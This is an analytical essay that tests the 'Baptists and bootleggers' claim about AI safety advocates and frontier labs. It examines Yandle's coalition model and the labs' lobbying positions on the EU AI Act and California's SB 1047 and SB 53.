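# What open conflict between AI safety advocates and frontier labs shows about their supposed alliance

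## What is the alleged alliance, and what would count against it?

"Baptists and bootleggers" is an American economist's term for a political coalition in which moral campaigners and profit-seeking businesses want the same regulation for different reasons. Since 2023, opponents of AI regulation have used it to describe the push for laws against severe harm from advanced AI. They say the moral campaigners are the safety advocates, the people and groups who campaign for such laws, including former employees of AI companies. The profit-seekers are the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If the critics are right, rules that advocates promote as safety measures would mainly protect a few large companies from competition.

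Over the same years, the supposed partners have fought in public. Labs have lobbied against state safety bills. Advocates and former employees have opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI has served subpoenas on nonprofits that criticised it. AI executives and investors have also funded super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Some of that money has gone into campaigns against legislators who wrote safety laws. Whether these conflicts rule out an alliance depends on exactly what the critics are claiming, and the theory they borrow requires much less than friendship between the partners.

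### Yandle's model

Bruce Yandle came to the model while trying to explain what he saw at work. When he began reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976, he expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many already knew it. More surprisingly, people in the regulated industries did not always object to costly rules, and some feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), an article written while Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained this by what each party gets. Regulators get a uniform rule that is easy to enforce. Companies get protection from competitors, new technology and losses, while the public sees only a measure for the public good.

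His example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it because they believe drinking is wrong, and worse on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sell illegally, gain a day each week without legal competitors. *Bootleggers and Baptists in the Garden of Good and Evil* (Shamoun and Yandle, 2016) describes them buying liquor on Saturday and reselling it at a profit the next day. Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, then watch that the authorities enforce it. Bootleggers spend part of their expected profit on politics. Yandle generalized from this in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that social regulation (rules on health, safety, the environment and the like) lasts when both kinds of group demand it, because neither moral argument nor campaign money is enough alone.

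Bootleggers and Baptists agree on less than it seems. Both want to stop legal alcohol sales on Sunday, but Baptists might well also like a ban on Sunday drinking, which would ruin the bootleggers. So the bootlegger usually supports a rule because of its details, while the Baptist cares about the principle behind it. Yandle's best illustration is the 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning exhaust gas, even if the station burned clean coal. Most environmental groups were pleased. So were the producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because the rule removed much of the advantage of their western rivals' cleaner coal.

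The two groups in such an alliance don't have to meet or like each other. Shamoun and Yandle write that in the classic case they never got together to conspire. The economist Adam Smith, Yandle's grandson and co-author, described the Baptists of the Prohibition years as "kind of oblivious" to the profits they were making for bootleggers, in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014). Art Carden, who reviewed the pair's book for the Independent Institute, expected real Baptist preachers to object to the idea that they were conspiring with real bootleggers, and replied that the theory doesn't imply this. The theory is only that a moral constituency and a financial one support the same policy.

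Something close to the literal case of bootleggers and Baptists still occurs in Arkansas, where the voters of a county can decide whether to allow alcohol sales. Horpedahl (2020), in *Arkansas’ Alcohol Fight*, notes that members of a political coalition may have little in common beyond their position on one specific issue. Horpedahl's journal article *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* examines the spending reports that campaigns in these elections must file, and finds that most of the money against legalisation came from liquor stores in neighbouring counties where sales were already legal. Churches gave money in some cases, and also helped in other ways. Because both groups took a side on a single ballot question and the law made them disclose their spending, this is unusually good evidence for a coalition, of a kind that disputes over AI rarely provide.

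### Four modes of coalition

By 2014 Yandle thought the partners did sometimes deal with each other. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2014), he and Smith distinguish four modes, which Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists Cause Economic Losses* summarizes.

In the covert mode, a business adopts the moral language itself. An industry might ask for limits on imports, arguing that foreign goods are shoddy and consumers need protection.

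In the noncooperative mode, bootleggers and Baptists pursue similar ends without working together. This is the Sunday closing law again.

In the cooperative mode, bootleggers support Baptist groups directly. Shamoun and Yandle give the example of American natural gas producers, which compete with coal. The producers made large contributions to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, while it was lobbying for expensive rules on coal-fired power stations.

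In the coordinated mode, politicians or officials assemble the coalition. Smith (2015), in *How the Affordable Care Act Empowers HHS to Cartelize the Health Care Industry*, describes the US health reform of 2010 this way. The White House brought drug makers, insurers and doctors' associations into the same effort as patient and consumer groups, and the bill's backers kept reshaping it to win business support while publicly scorning those same businesses.

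Accounts of the noncooperative mode differ. Sloboda (2017), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a review of the book for an economics journal, takes the term to mean that one group splits and one of its factions sides with the other group. For instance, new-technology companies might join campaigners against older companies in their industry. Carolina Journal's reading fits the Sunday example better, but Sloboda's is still relevant because AI companies do not all take the same position on regulation.

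### How the model reached AI

The investor Marc Andreessen brought the model into the AI debate with his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. The firm's introduction to *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023) presented the essay as an effort to dispel fears about AI's risks to humanity. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Andreessen called the people spreading what he saw as a moral panic "Baptists" and the people taking advantage of it "Bootleggers". In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle himself discussed the May 2023 Senate testimony in which OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked for an agency that would license AI systems. Yandle thought that a government-sheltered market could give OpenAI a first-mover advantage, since the company would help set the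 standards for everyone else. Later the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called AI safety advocates the Baptists and rent-seeking incumbent AI companies the bootleggers, though it granted that many of the advocates are sincere. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar charge against Anthropic in particular.

### A weak claim and a strong one

These critics are not all saying the same thing, and the four modes help to pull two claims apart.

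The weak alliance claim, which corresponds to the noncooperative mode, is that labs and safety advocates want the same rules on bill after bill, whether or not they ever work together. The strong alliance claim, which corresponds to the cooperative and coordinated modes, is that they also help each other with money, staff, political cover or joint planning. R Street's argument depends only on the weak claim. R Street describes sincere campaigners whose fears create an opening for companies that would like to raise their rivals' costs, and says the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the law directly.

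The covert mode supports neither claim, because a company that talks like a safety campaigner can do without real ones. Yandle comes close to describing this mode when he finds both the Baptist's moral appeal and the bootlegger's interest in one witness, Altman. If he is right, that is a reason to distrust what OpenAI says about regulation, but not yet evidence that OpenAI and the advocates want the same law.

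If the weak claim is true, labs and advocates will take the same side when a safety bill comes up. A lab that lobbies to kill a bill the advocates are lobbying to pass contradicts the weak claim for that bill. It also contradicts the strong claim, which includes the weak one and adds joint planning, because the two groups can hardly be planning a law together while one of them tries to stop it. One such bill does not refute the general claim, which is about a pattern, but several in a row would come close.

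Lawsuits, subpoenas and insults are a different kind of evidence, because they show how the parties treat each other but not what each wants from the legislature. A Baptist may report a bootlegger to the sheriff, and both may still vote for the Sunday closing law. Such hostility counts against the strong claim, at least for the people involved, but not against the weak one, which is why defenders of the model can answer that public conflict is compatible with it. Election spending can be either kind of evidence. If donors try to defeat a legislator because she wrote a safety law, and want other legislators to notice, they have taken a position on the law as well as on her.

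Evidence for the strong claim would include a lab's grants to an advocacy group, staff moving between the two, a bill they drafted together, or one publicly defending the other when it is under attack. Evidence on the weak claim consists mostly of letters of support and opposition, lobbying records and requests for amendments.

General statements in favour of regulation are weak evidence, because they don't commit a company to any particular text. Altman proposed a licensing agency at a hearing, but a company can want such an agency and still oppose every bill under consideration. Amendments are harder to interpret. If a lab opposes a bill, wins changes and then endorses the result, it now supports the same text as the advocates, but the advocates wanted the earlier one. Yandle's point about details applies here, but it is consistent with two explanations. The lab may have got the clause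 it stands to profit from, or it may have accepted a law it disliked because the alternative was worse. Smith quotes the president of the US Chamber of Commerce giving the second kind of reason for joining the talks over health reform: "If you don't get in this game . . . you're on the menu".

The same coalition can also agree on one clause of a bill and split over the next, so asking only whether a group is for or against the whole bill can mislead. In Smith's account of the health reform, insurers welcomed a rule requiring every citizen to buy insurance but fought a proposal for a public insurer that would compete with them. Later, unhappy with the costs in the bill, their lobby published a report saying that it would raise premiums.

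This problem is especially acute with preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. An AI company may truthfully say that it wants regulation, and mean one federal rulebook that would cancel the state laws advocates have fought for. The model gives some reason to expect advocates and labs to agree on federal rules. Yandle noted in 1999 that industries with national markets like uniform federal rules, and that environmentalists liked them too, because lobbying for one federal statute is easier than working in fifty state capitols. If AI safety advocates nevertheless defend state laws against a federal override that labs want, the two are on opposite sides, even though both would say they favour regulating AI.

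No record establishes motive. Yandle allowed that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic", and asked who could know. A lab that endorses a safety bill might expect to gain from it, believe in it, or both, and its endorsement satisfies the weak claim in each case. So agreement on a bill does not by itself show that anyone is a bootlegger.

The opposite danger is a theory that nothing could refute. Smith said in his 2014 interview that when the bootlegger cannot be seen, "it doesn't mean they're not there". That is sensible advice for starting an investigation, but as a conclusion it would let an absent bootlegger confirm the theory as well as a present one. Yandle and three co-authors drew a similar complaint when they applied the model to electronic cigarettes. A response on the Yale Journal on Regulation's *E-Cigarette Regulation* page called the theory intriguing but argued that they had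 taken it too far in this case. People can at least check the weak and strong claims by looking at who backed which bill and who helped whom.

### Capture is a separate question

Critics of the alleged alliance often call it regulatory capture, and the two are easy to confuse. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad laws that no company lobbied for and successful lobbying for good ones.

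In the older economic literature, capture usually meant the bootlegger's kind, in which established companies seek strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues also count lobbying to weaken regulation, which worried their interviewees more. In 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, a majority voiced concern that capture would leave the United States with rules that were too weak, or with none, though most did not think capture had already happened. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the sample leaves out the industry's view.

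So a lab that defeats a good safety bill may have achieved regulatory capture through the same act that shows it was not allied with the advocates. Evidence against the alliance therefore doesn't show that the labs behaved well. Shamoun and Yandle also accept that a law backed by both bootleggers and Baptists may be good for society, so evidence for the alliance wouldn't show that a law is bad. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some talk of capture, particularly when companies make accusations that seem to serve their own interests, and they include Andreessen and his firm among their examples. An investor who would profit from light regulation also has an interest in the argument. That does not make Andreessen wrong about the advocates, but it is a reason to look at the bills themselves.

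### Neither side is a single actor

One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues warned against treating the industry as monolithic, since its members come to policy debates with different motives. Frontier labs compete, and a rule that suits a company with a large safety staff may hinder one that gives its models away. The weak claim could therefore be true of Anthropic but false of Meta on the same bill. On Sloboda's reading of the noncooperative mode, that would still be a Baptist-and-bootlegger coalition, though a much smaller one than critics suggest when they speak of "the AI companies".

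A company also acts through more than one channel. It may keep quiet about a bill while its trade association opposes it, or endorse a bill in public while lobbying in private to weaken it. When an executive gives their own money to a super PAC, the donation is good evidence of what the executive wants but weaker evidence of what the company wants.

The advocates also differ among themselves. R Street describes a diverse community whose worries range from job losses to human extinction and whose proposals vary. Some advocates would be satisfied with a law requiring labs to publish their safety plans, while others want to halt the most advanced development. A lab could support the same law as the first group and still be the main target of the second. Advocates also differ over accepting money from labs. A lab's grant to one advocacy group is evidence about that lab and that group, but it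 does not make a rival organisation that refuses such money part of an alliance.

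## Did the labs back the first major state safety bill, SB 1047?

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems, enforce safety standards and revoke licences when necessary. Few rules could suit an alliance of Baptists and bootleggers better than licensing, and the head of the best-known lab was publicly asking for it.

Before SB 1047, OpenAI had lobbied for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on European Commission documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. The draft Act put its heaviest duties on "high risk" systems. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials, who recorded the company's concern that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, OpenAI sent officials a white paper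 arguing that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not in itself high-risk, though people might put it to high-risk uses. The company also recommended scrapping an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that could pass for human work. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties.

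The white paper was eight months older than the testimony, and OpenAI may have changed its position in between, so these documents don't quite show that Altman contradicted himself. But in the same month as the testimony, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a warning he later withdrew. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained to Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but rejected any proposal to make them a legal minimum.

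OpenAI was clearly acting in its own interest here, but it wanted lighter duties for general-purpose models, whereas a bootlegger wants strict rules. Google and Microsoft also wanted lighter duties for these models. They argued that the burden should fall on the companies that apply a model to a risky task, which are often smaller than the companies that build it. A company can ask for lighter duties without help from a safety campaign.

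Unlike Altman's proposed agency and the EU Act, California's SB 1047 was the safety advocates' own bill, and every major lab had to decide what to say about it.

### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, and his office named three sponsors for this one, none of them a lab: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (a youth group campaigning on AI harms) and Economic Security Action California. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blogger's sympathetic account, credits the three with much of the bill's detail as well as its support.

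The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses in August, would have applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that trained such a model further would have been covered only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could have changed only with inflation.

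Before training the model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol, which was the centre of the bill. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for "critical harm" and what safeguards it would use. The company had to publish it, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause such harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to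 report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

The shutdown requirement caused a great deal of alarm. In its final form, it covered only a model's training and the copies the developer controlled, so a company that had given its model away did not have to be able to switch off other people's copies.

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue developers who violated it, and seek damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered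 how good its protocol was and whether it was worse than those of comparable companies.

The bill let employees report to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law, or that any of its models posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company was breaking no law. It barred the company from stopping or punishing them. These protections extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on the risks.

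In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) listed stronger measures he had rejected, including making developers automatically liable for damage, letting members of the public sue them, and requiring a state licence to release a model. The advocates' bill therefore required less of the labs than Altman had suggested to the Senate a year before. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, supported the bill as "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

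### How the bill changed

The first version of the bill was stricter in some ways. It centered on what the law firm Foley & Lardner, in *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, described as a "positive safety determination", meaning a developer's reasonable belief that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. It would also have created a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

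Some of the pressure to change the bill came from people inside the labs. In June an Assembly committee recommended broader protection for whistleblowers, shortly after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter asking for it. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she helped add the protections because insiders felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements.

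The August amendments mostly went the other way, and many of them followed requests from a lab. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) had sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a "support if amended" letter, promising support only if legislators made all its changes. It wanted the state to stop judging safety plans in advance. Companies would have to publish a plan and be honest about it, but would decide what went into it. A company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability. Anthropic called this deterrence, and argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to write detailed rules.

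| Request in July 2024 | In the final bill? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Yes, but some of its powers went to another state agency |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: the main penalties required harm or imminent danger, but the Attorney General could seek a court order earlier |
| Make the quality of the safety plan count in deciding liability | Yes |
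| Drop the rules on pricing of computing power and models | Yes |
| Remove mentions of perjury | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | No |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No |

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It did not directly ask Newsom to sign. Amodei still worried about how the state would run the audits and about court orders issued before any harm had occurred.

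### Who opposed it

OpenAI (2024) came out against the bill on the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Wiener that he agreed with the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. He argued that national security agencies should handle biological and nuclear risks, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. Wiener was nearly right, because Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the rules but found no particular fault with the bill's testing, audits or published protocols.

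Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. Meta objected in a June letter, in which its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained that there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests and that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The Washington Examiner quoted these passages in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

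Andreessen Horowitz (2024), whose co-founder had brought the Baptists and bootleggers argument into the AI debate, objected to the bill in a letter of 2 August. Much of the letter concerned wording that had changed by the end of the month, such as the perjury clause and a definition of shutdown that seemed to include models outside the developer's control. Its wider objection was that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must pay for outside counsel, so the bill would handicap small firms and open projects "to the benefit of big tech". But the firm also wrote that the bill had drawn pushback from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". If the bill would have benefited the big developers so much, it is strange that almost all of them opposed it.

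The wider business lobby also opposed the bill. After the August amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups told legislators in a *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of fine-tuning could repair it. Free-market critics were on the same side as the supposed bootleggers they accuse. The R Street Institute, which itself makes the Baptists-and-bootleggers charge, hosts the *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, in which opponents warned that the bill would harm innovation and American leadership in AI.

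Elon Musk was the other exception, besides Anthropic. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a supporter of the bill, lists Musk among those who praised it. His company xAI builds frontier models, so the bill could have applied to his own business. His praise is still weaker evidence of a lab's support than a company's letter setting out which clauses it accepts.

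### Who would have gained?

SB 1047 put its duties on the largest developers and exempted nearly everyone else. The critics expect large labs to want rules that raise their rivals' costs, but a lab could gain from this bill only if the bill harmed small firms indirectly. The opponents suggested two ways this could happen.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold would soon catch startups, because training was becoming so expensive. The firm's evidence that startups were already spending that much is weak, since it mostly shows how much money they had raised, not what any one model cost to train. But a startup that did cross the threshold would have faced fixed costs, such as lawyers and auditors, that a much larger company could easily absorb. Those costs would have been a real barrier to entry, though only for firms rich enough to train a frontier model.

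Open models offered a more plausible route. Many startups build on models that larger companies release for anyone to use and modify, and Meta was the largest American supplier. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' fears that liability would discourage Meta from releasing more of them. Startups would then have had to buy access to closed models. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, warned of greater reliance on proprietary systems. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported his aims but feared for the open-source community.

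This second route implies that Meta should have opposed the bill and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sold access to closed models, should have supported it. Meta did oppose it, but so did OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic came to favor it only after the legislature had made about half of the changes Anthropic wanted.

It is quite possible, as a defender of the model could reply, that a lab would gain on its rivals and still lose overall because the new liability cost more than the weaker competition was worth. But in that case, those labs had no profit motive to join the coalition as bootleggers.

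Anthropic is a harder case because it had already adopted a safety plan of the kind the bill would require. Amodei complained in his letter that some companies still had no plan and others were vague about theirs, and a law that forced competitors to catch up would have cost them more than it cost Anthropic. But Anthropic itself said that OpenAI and Google had adopted similar plans, so the same advantage was open to them and they turned it down. In July Anthropic also asked for a power to raise the computing and cost thresholds, so that the law would cover fewer models, and for a minimum cost before further training counted as a new model. Those requests make little sense for a firm trying to burden small rivals. Others, like a longer deadline for reporting incidents, would have made compliance easier for Anthropic. Self-interest may well have shaped the letter, but mostly a regulated company's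 ordinary interest in a lighter rule.

### Did the objectors want another kind of regulation?

The critics have a better answer in Yandle's point about details. Altman had asked for a licence, and Wiener had refused to put one in the bill. OpenAI might have opposed SB 1047 because it imposed the costs of regulation without the barrier to entry, while still hoping for a different law that it and the advocates could agree on.

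OpenAI's preference for federal rules, which is common in industries with national markets, partly fits this reading. Kwon could also cite members of Congress from California who opposed the bill. He named federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. By his description, one backed the new US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to computing resources for research, and a third funded AI education. But he did not describe any of them as placing duties on labs, and he did not mention a licence. If OpenAI was waiting for a binding federal law, it would naturally have named that law in this letter.

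Californians also did not have to choose between state and federal rules. The bill had a clause saying it would not apply where federal law overrode it, and Wiener had said he would be very happy for Congress to step in. The labs' worry about a patchwork of state laws was still reasonable, since other states could have passed different laws while Congress did nothing. Anthropic accepted that Washington might in theory be the best place for such rules but doubted that Congress would act in time.

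In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), called the federal efforts that OpenAI cited "woefully inadequate" because those efforts neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a dangerous product. They added that OpenAI had already made most of the bill's commitments voluntarily, to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. In their view, the main difference was that the law would make the company show the public that it was keeping them. William Saunders had worked on the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on policy, and both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They were hardly neutral, but the commitments were public and anyone could compare them with the bill.

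The argument about innovation is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's support for other forms of regulation. If strict rules drive engineers out of California, strict federal rules might drive them out of the United States, and the licence Altman proposed would have been stricter than anything in SB 1047. Saunders and Kokotajlo dismissed the threatened exodus as contrived. They said OpenAI had made a similar threat over the EU's AI Act, and argued that the bill would bind anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. Andreessen Horowitz, however, found nothing in the text that limited the bill to companies doing business in the state, and thought a California statute could not constitutionally reach developers elsewhere.

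Meta's objection makes sense without assuming a hidden motive. A company that gives its model away loses control over what people do with it, but the bill would still have required it to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause a catastrophe. A narrower duty or an exemption would have fixed this, but would also have moved the law further from what advocates wanted. OpenAI barely used this argument, although it might have helped to win over the bill's critics. Kwon mentioned open models only to say that the trade-offs between open and closed models were best left to federal authorities.

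The stated reasons are equally consistent with wanting a federal licence and with wanting no binding rules for the time being. The EU white paper and the list of federal bills make the second explanation a little more likely for OpenAI, but I think the evidence supports no more than that. Either way, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not want the law that the advocates had written, so the weak alliance claim is false for all three on this bill.

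### Employees and the governor

Some of the labs' staff disagreed with their employers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that in September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill. They warned that powerful models might soon help people obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. These employees sided with the safety movement, but when employees ask the governor to sign a bill that their management wants him to veto, their support is poor evidence that the company belongs to the coalition.

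The state Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. After a summer of lobbying, the Senate passed it again 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and the Assembly approved it 48 to 16. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024) did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which would give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

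The governor's reasons fit the alliance claim poorly. He faulted the bill for sparing small developers, the firms it was supposedly going to crush. A law that answered this complaint would have extended the burden to them, which is closer to what a bootlegger among the large labs might want. His second complaint resembles the argument OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had made in Brussels, that regulators should look at how people use a general-purpose model before calling it high-risk. The veto message does not show whether the labs had persuaded him. He promised to work with the legislature on another attempt, and a year later Anthropic (2025) endorsed the resulting bill, SB 53.

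## Did the labs support the safety bills that followed?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. One of its leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report discussed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that the group's recommendations mostly mirrored what Newsom had vetoed, except that the group said little about legal liability. Wiener then wrote a new bill, SB 53, to put the recommendations into law. SB 53 left out liability, which had been one of opponents' main objections, so it is a better test of whether the labs would accept any binding state safety law.

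### California's SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators that September, says the bill took "a very light-touch approach". Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must follow it, but the state does not set a standard for how good the framework has to be. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

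With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Frontier developers with less revenue must also report incidents, but otherwise need only publish basic information about each model.

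Legislators had already cut a lot from the bill to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and took away the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covered. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which made the loss of the audits worse. Without auditors, as Transformer pointed out, the state would learn of a broken promise mainly from insiders, and the bill no longer protected outside testers who reported one.

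Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and the economic justice group Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project. Dozens of advocacy groups, several unions and one frontier lab, Anthropic, registered their support. Two technology trade associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz are not listed as supporters or opponents.

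Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the latest amendments. In the letter that the committee reproduced, it told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many other labs already did, and that without a law, competition might tempt labs to cut back their safety programmes. It preferred the bill's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53 contained all three of the changes that legislators had refused Anthropic in 2024: 15 days to report incidents, no whistleblower protection for contractors, and no identity checks on large cloud customers. The bill was therefore much closer to Anthropic's own proposal than to the advocates' first one. Both Anthropic and the advocates supported the final text, but no other big lab registered its support.

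Tech Policy Press reported that TechNet's members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so Anthropic was backing a bill that its own trade association resisted. Membership in an association is therefore poor evidence of a lab's position, and it would be unfair to attribute TechNet's objections to OpenAI or Meta without further evidence.

In a letter to the legislature, TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber objected that SB 53 exempted small developers. They wanted the law to cover dangerous models whatever the size of the company, and cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model. Critics of the alleged alliance expect large companies to want small firms to share the burden. But in the same letter the groups also asked for changes that would weaken the law: a 60-day period to correct violations, milder penalties and more protection for trade secrets. In arguing that company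 size shouldn't matter, they were also repeating a point from the veto message of Newsom, who would have to sign the bill.

### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

OpenAI's main intervention was a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The letter did not mention SB 53 by name. In it, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

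Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which helped draft SB 53, called this an attempt to "gut" the bill. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards". The Decoder reported both statements in *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

Kwon was right in a formal sense, since OpenAI registered no opposition and Lehane did not ask for a veto. But Lehane's proposal would have let OpenAI comply with California's law without doing anything new. Either signing the EU code or committing to federal testing would have been enough, and Lehane mentioned that OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code and had also committed to the testing. According to Transformer, most other frontier labs, apart from Meta, had signed the code too. Publication was central to SB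 53, but the code, Transformer noted, requires companies to write safety frameworks without requiring them to publish the frameworks in full.

Lehane reasonably argued that federal agencies can run tests a state can't, including those that need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is a reason to leave testing to the federal government, but it hardly justifies excusing a company from publishing its safety plan or from protecting employees who report violations of it.

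The final law adopted a much narrower form of harmonisation, which lets California accept incident reporting under federal rules if those rules are at least as strict. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that the state had created a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, and Meta called the law "a positive step" (Fortune, 2025).

Press accounts of the two companies' earlier conduct disagree. GovTech counted Meta and OpenAI among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents", while Tech Policy Press, citing Politico, said only that neither had openly championed it. For OpenAI, the letter is better evidence than either account. In it, OpenAI asked for a change so large that it would have helped the company nearly as much as defeating the bill. That position was milder than the one it took on SB 1047, but stronger than the word "comments" suggests.

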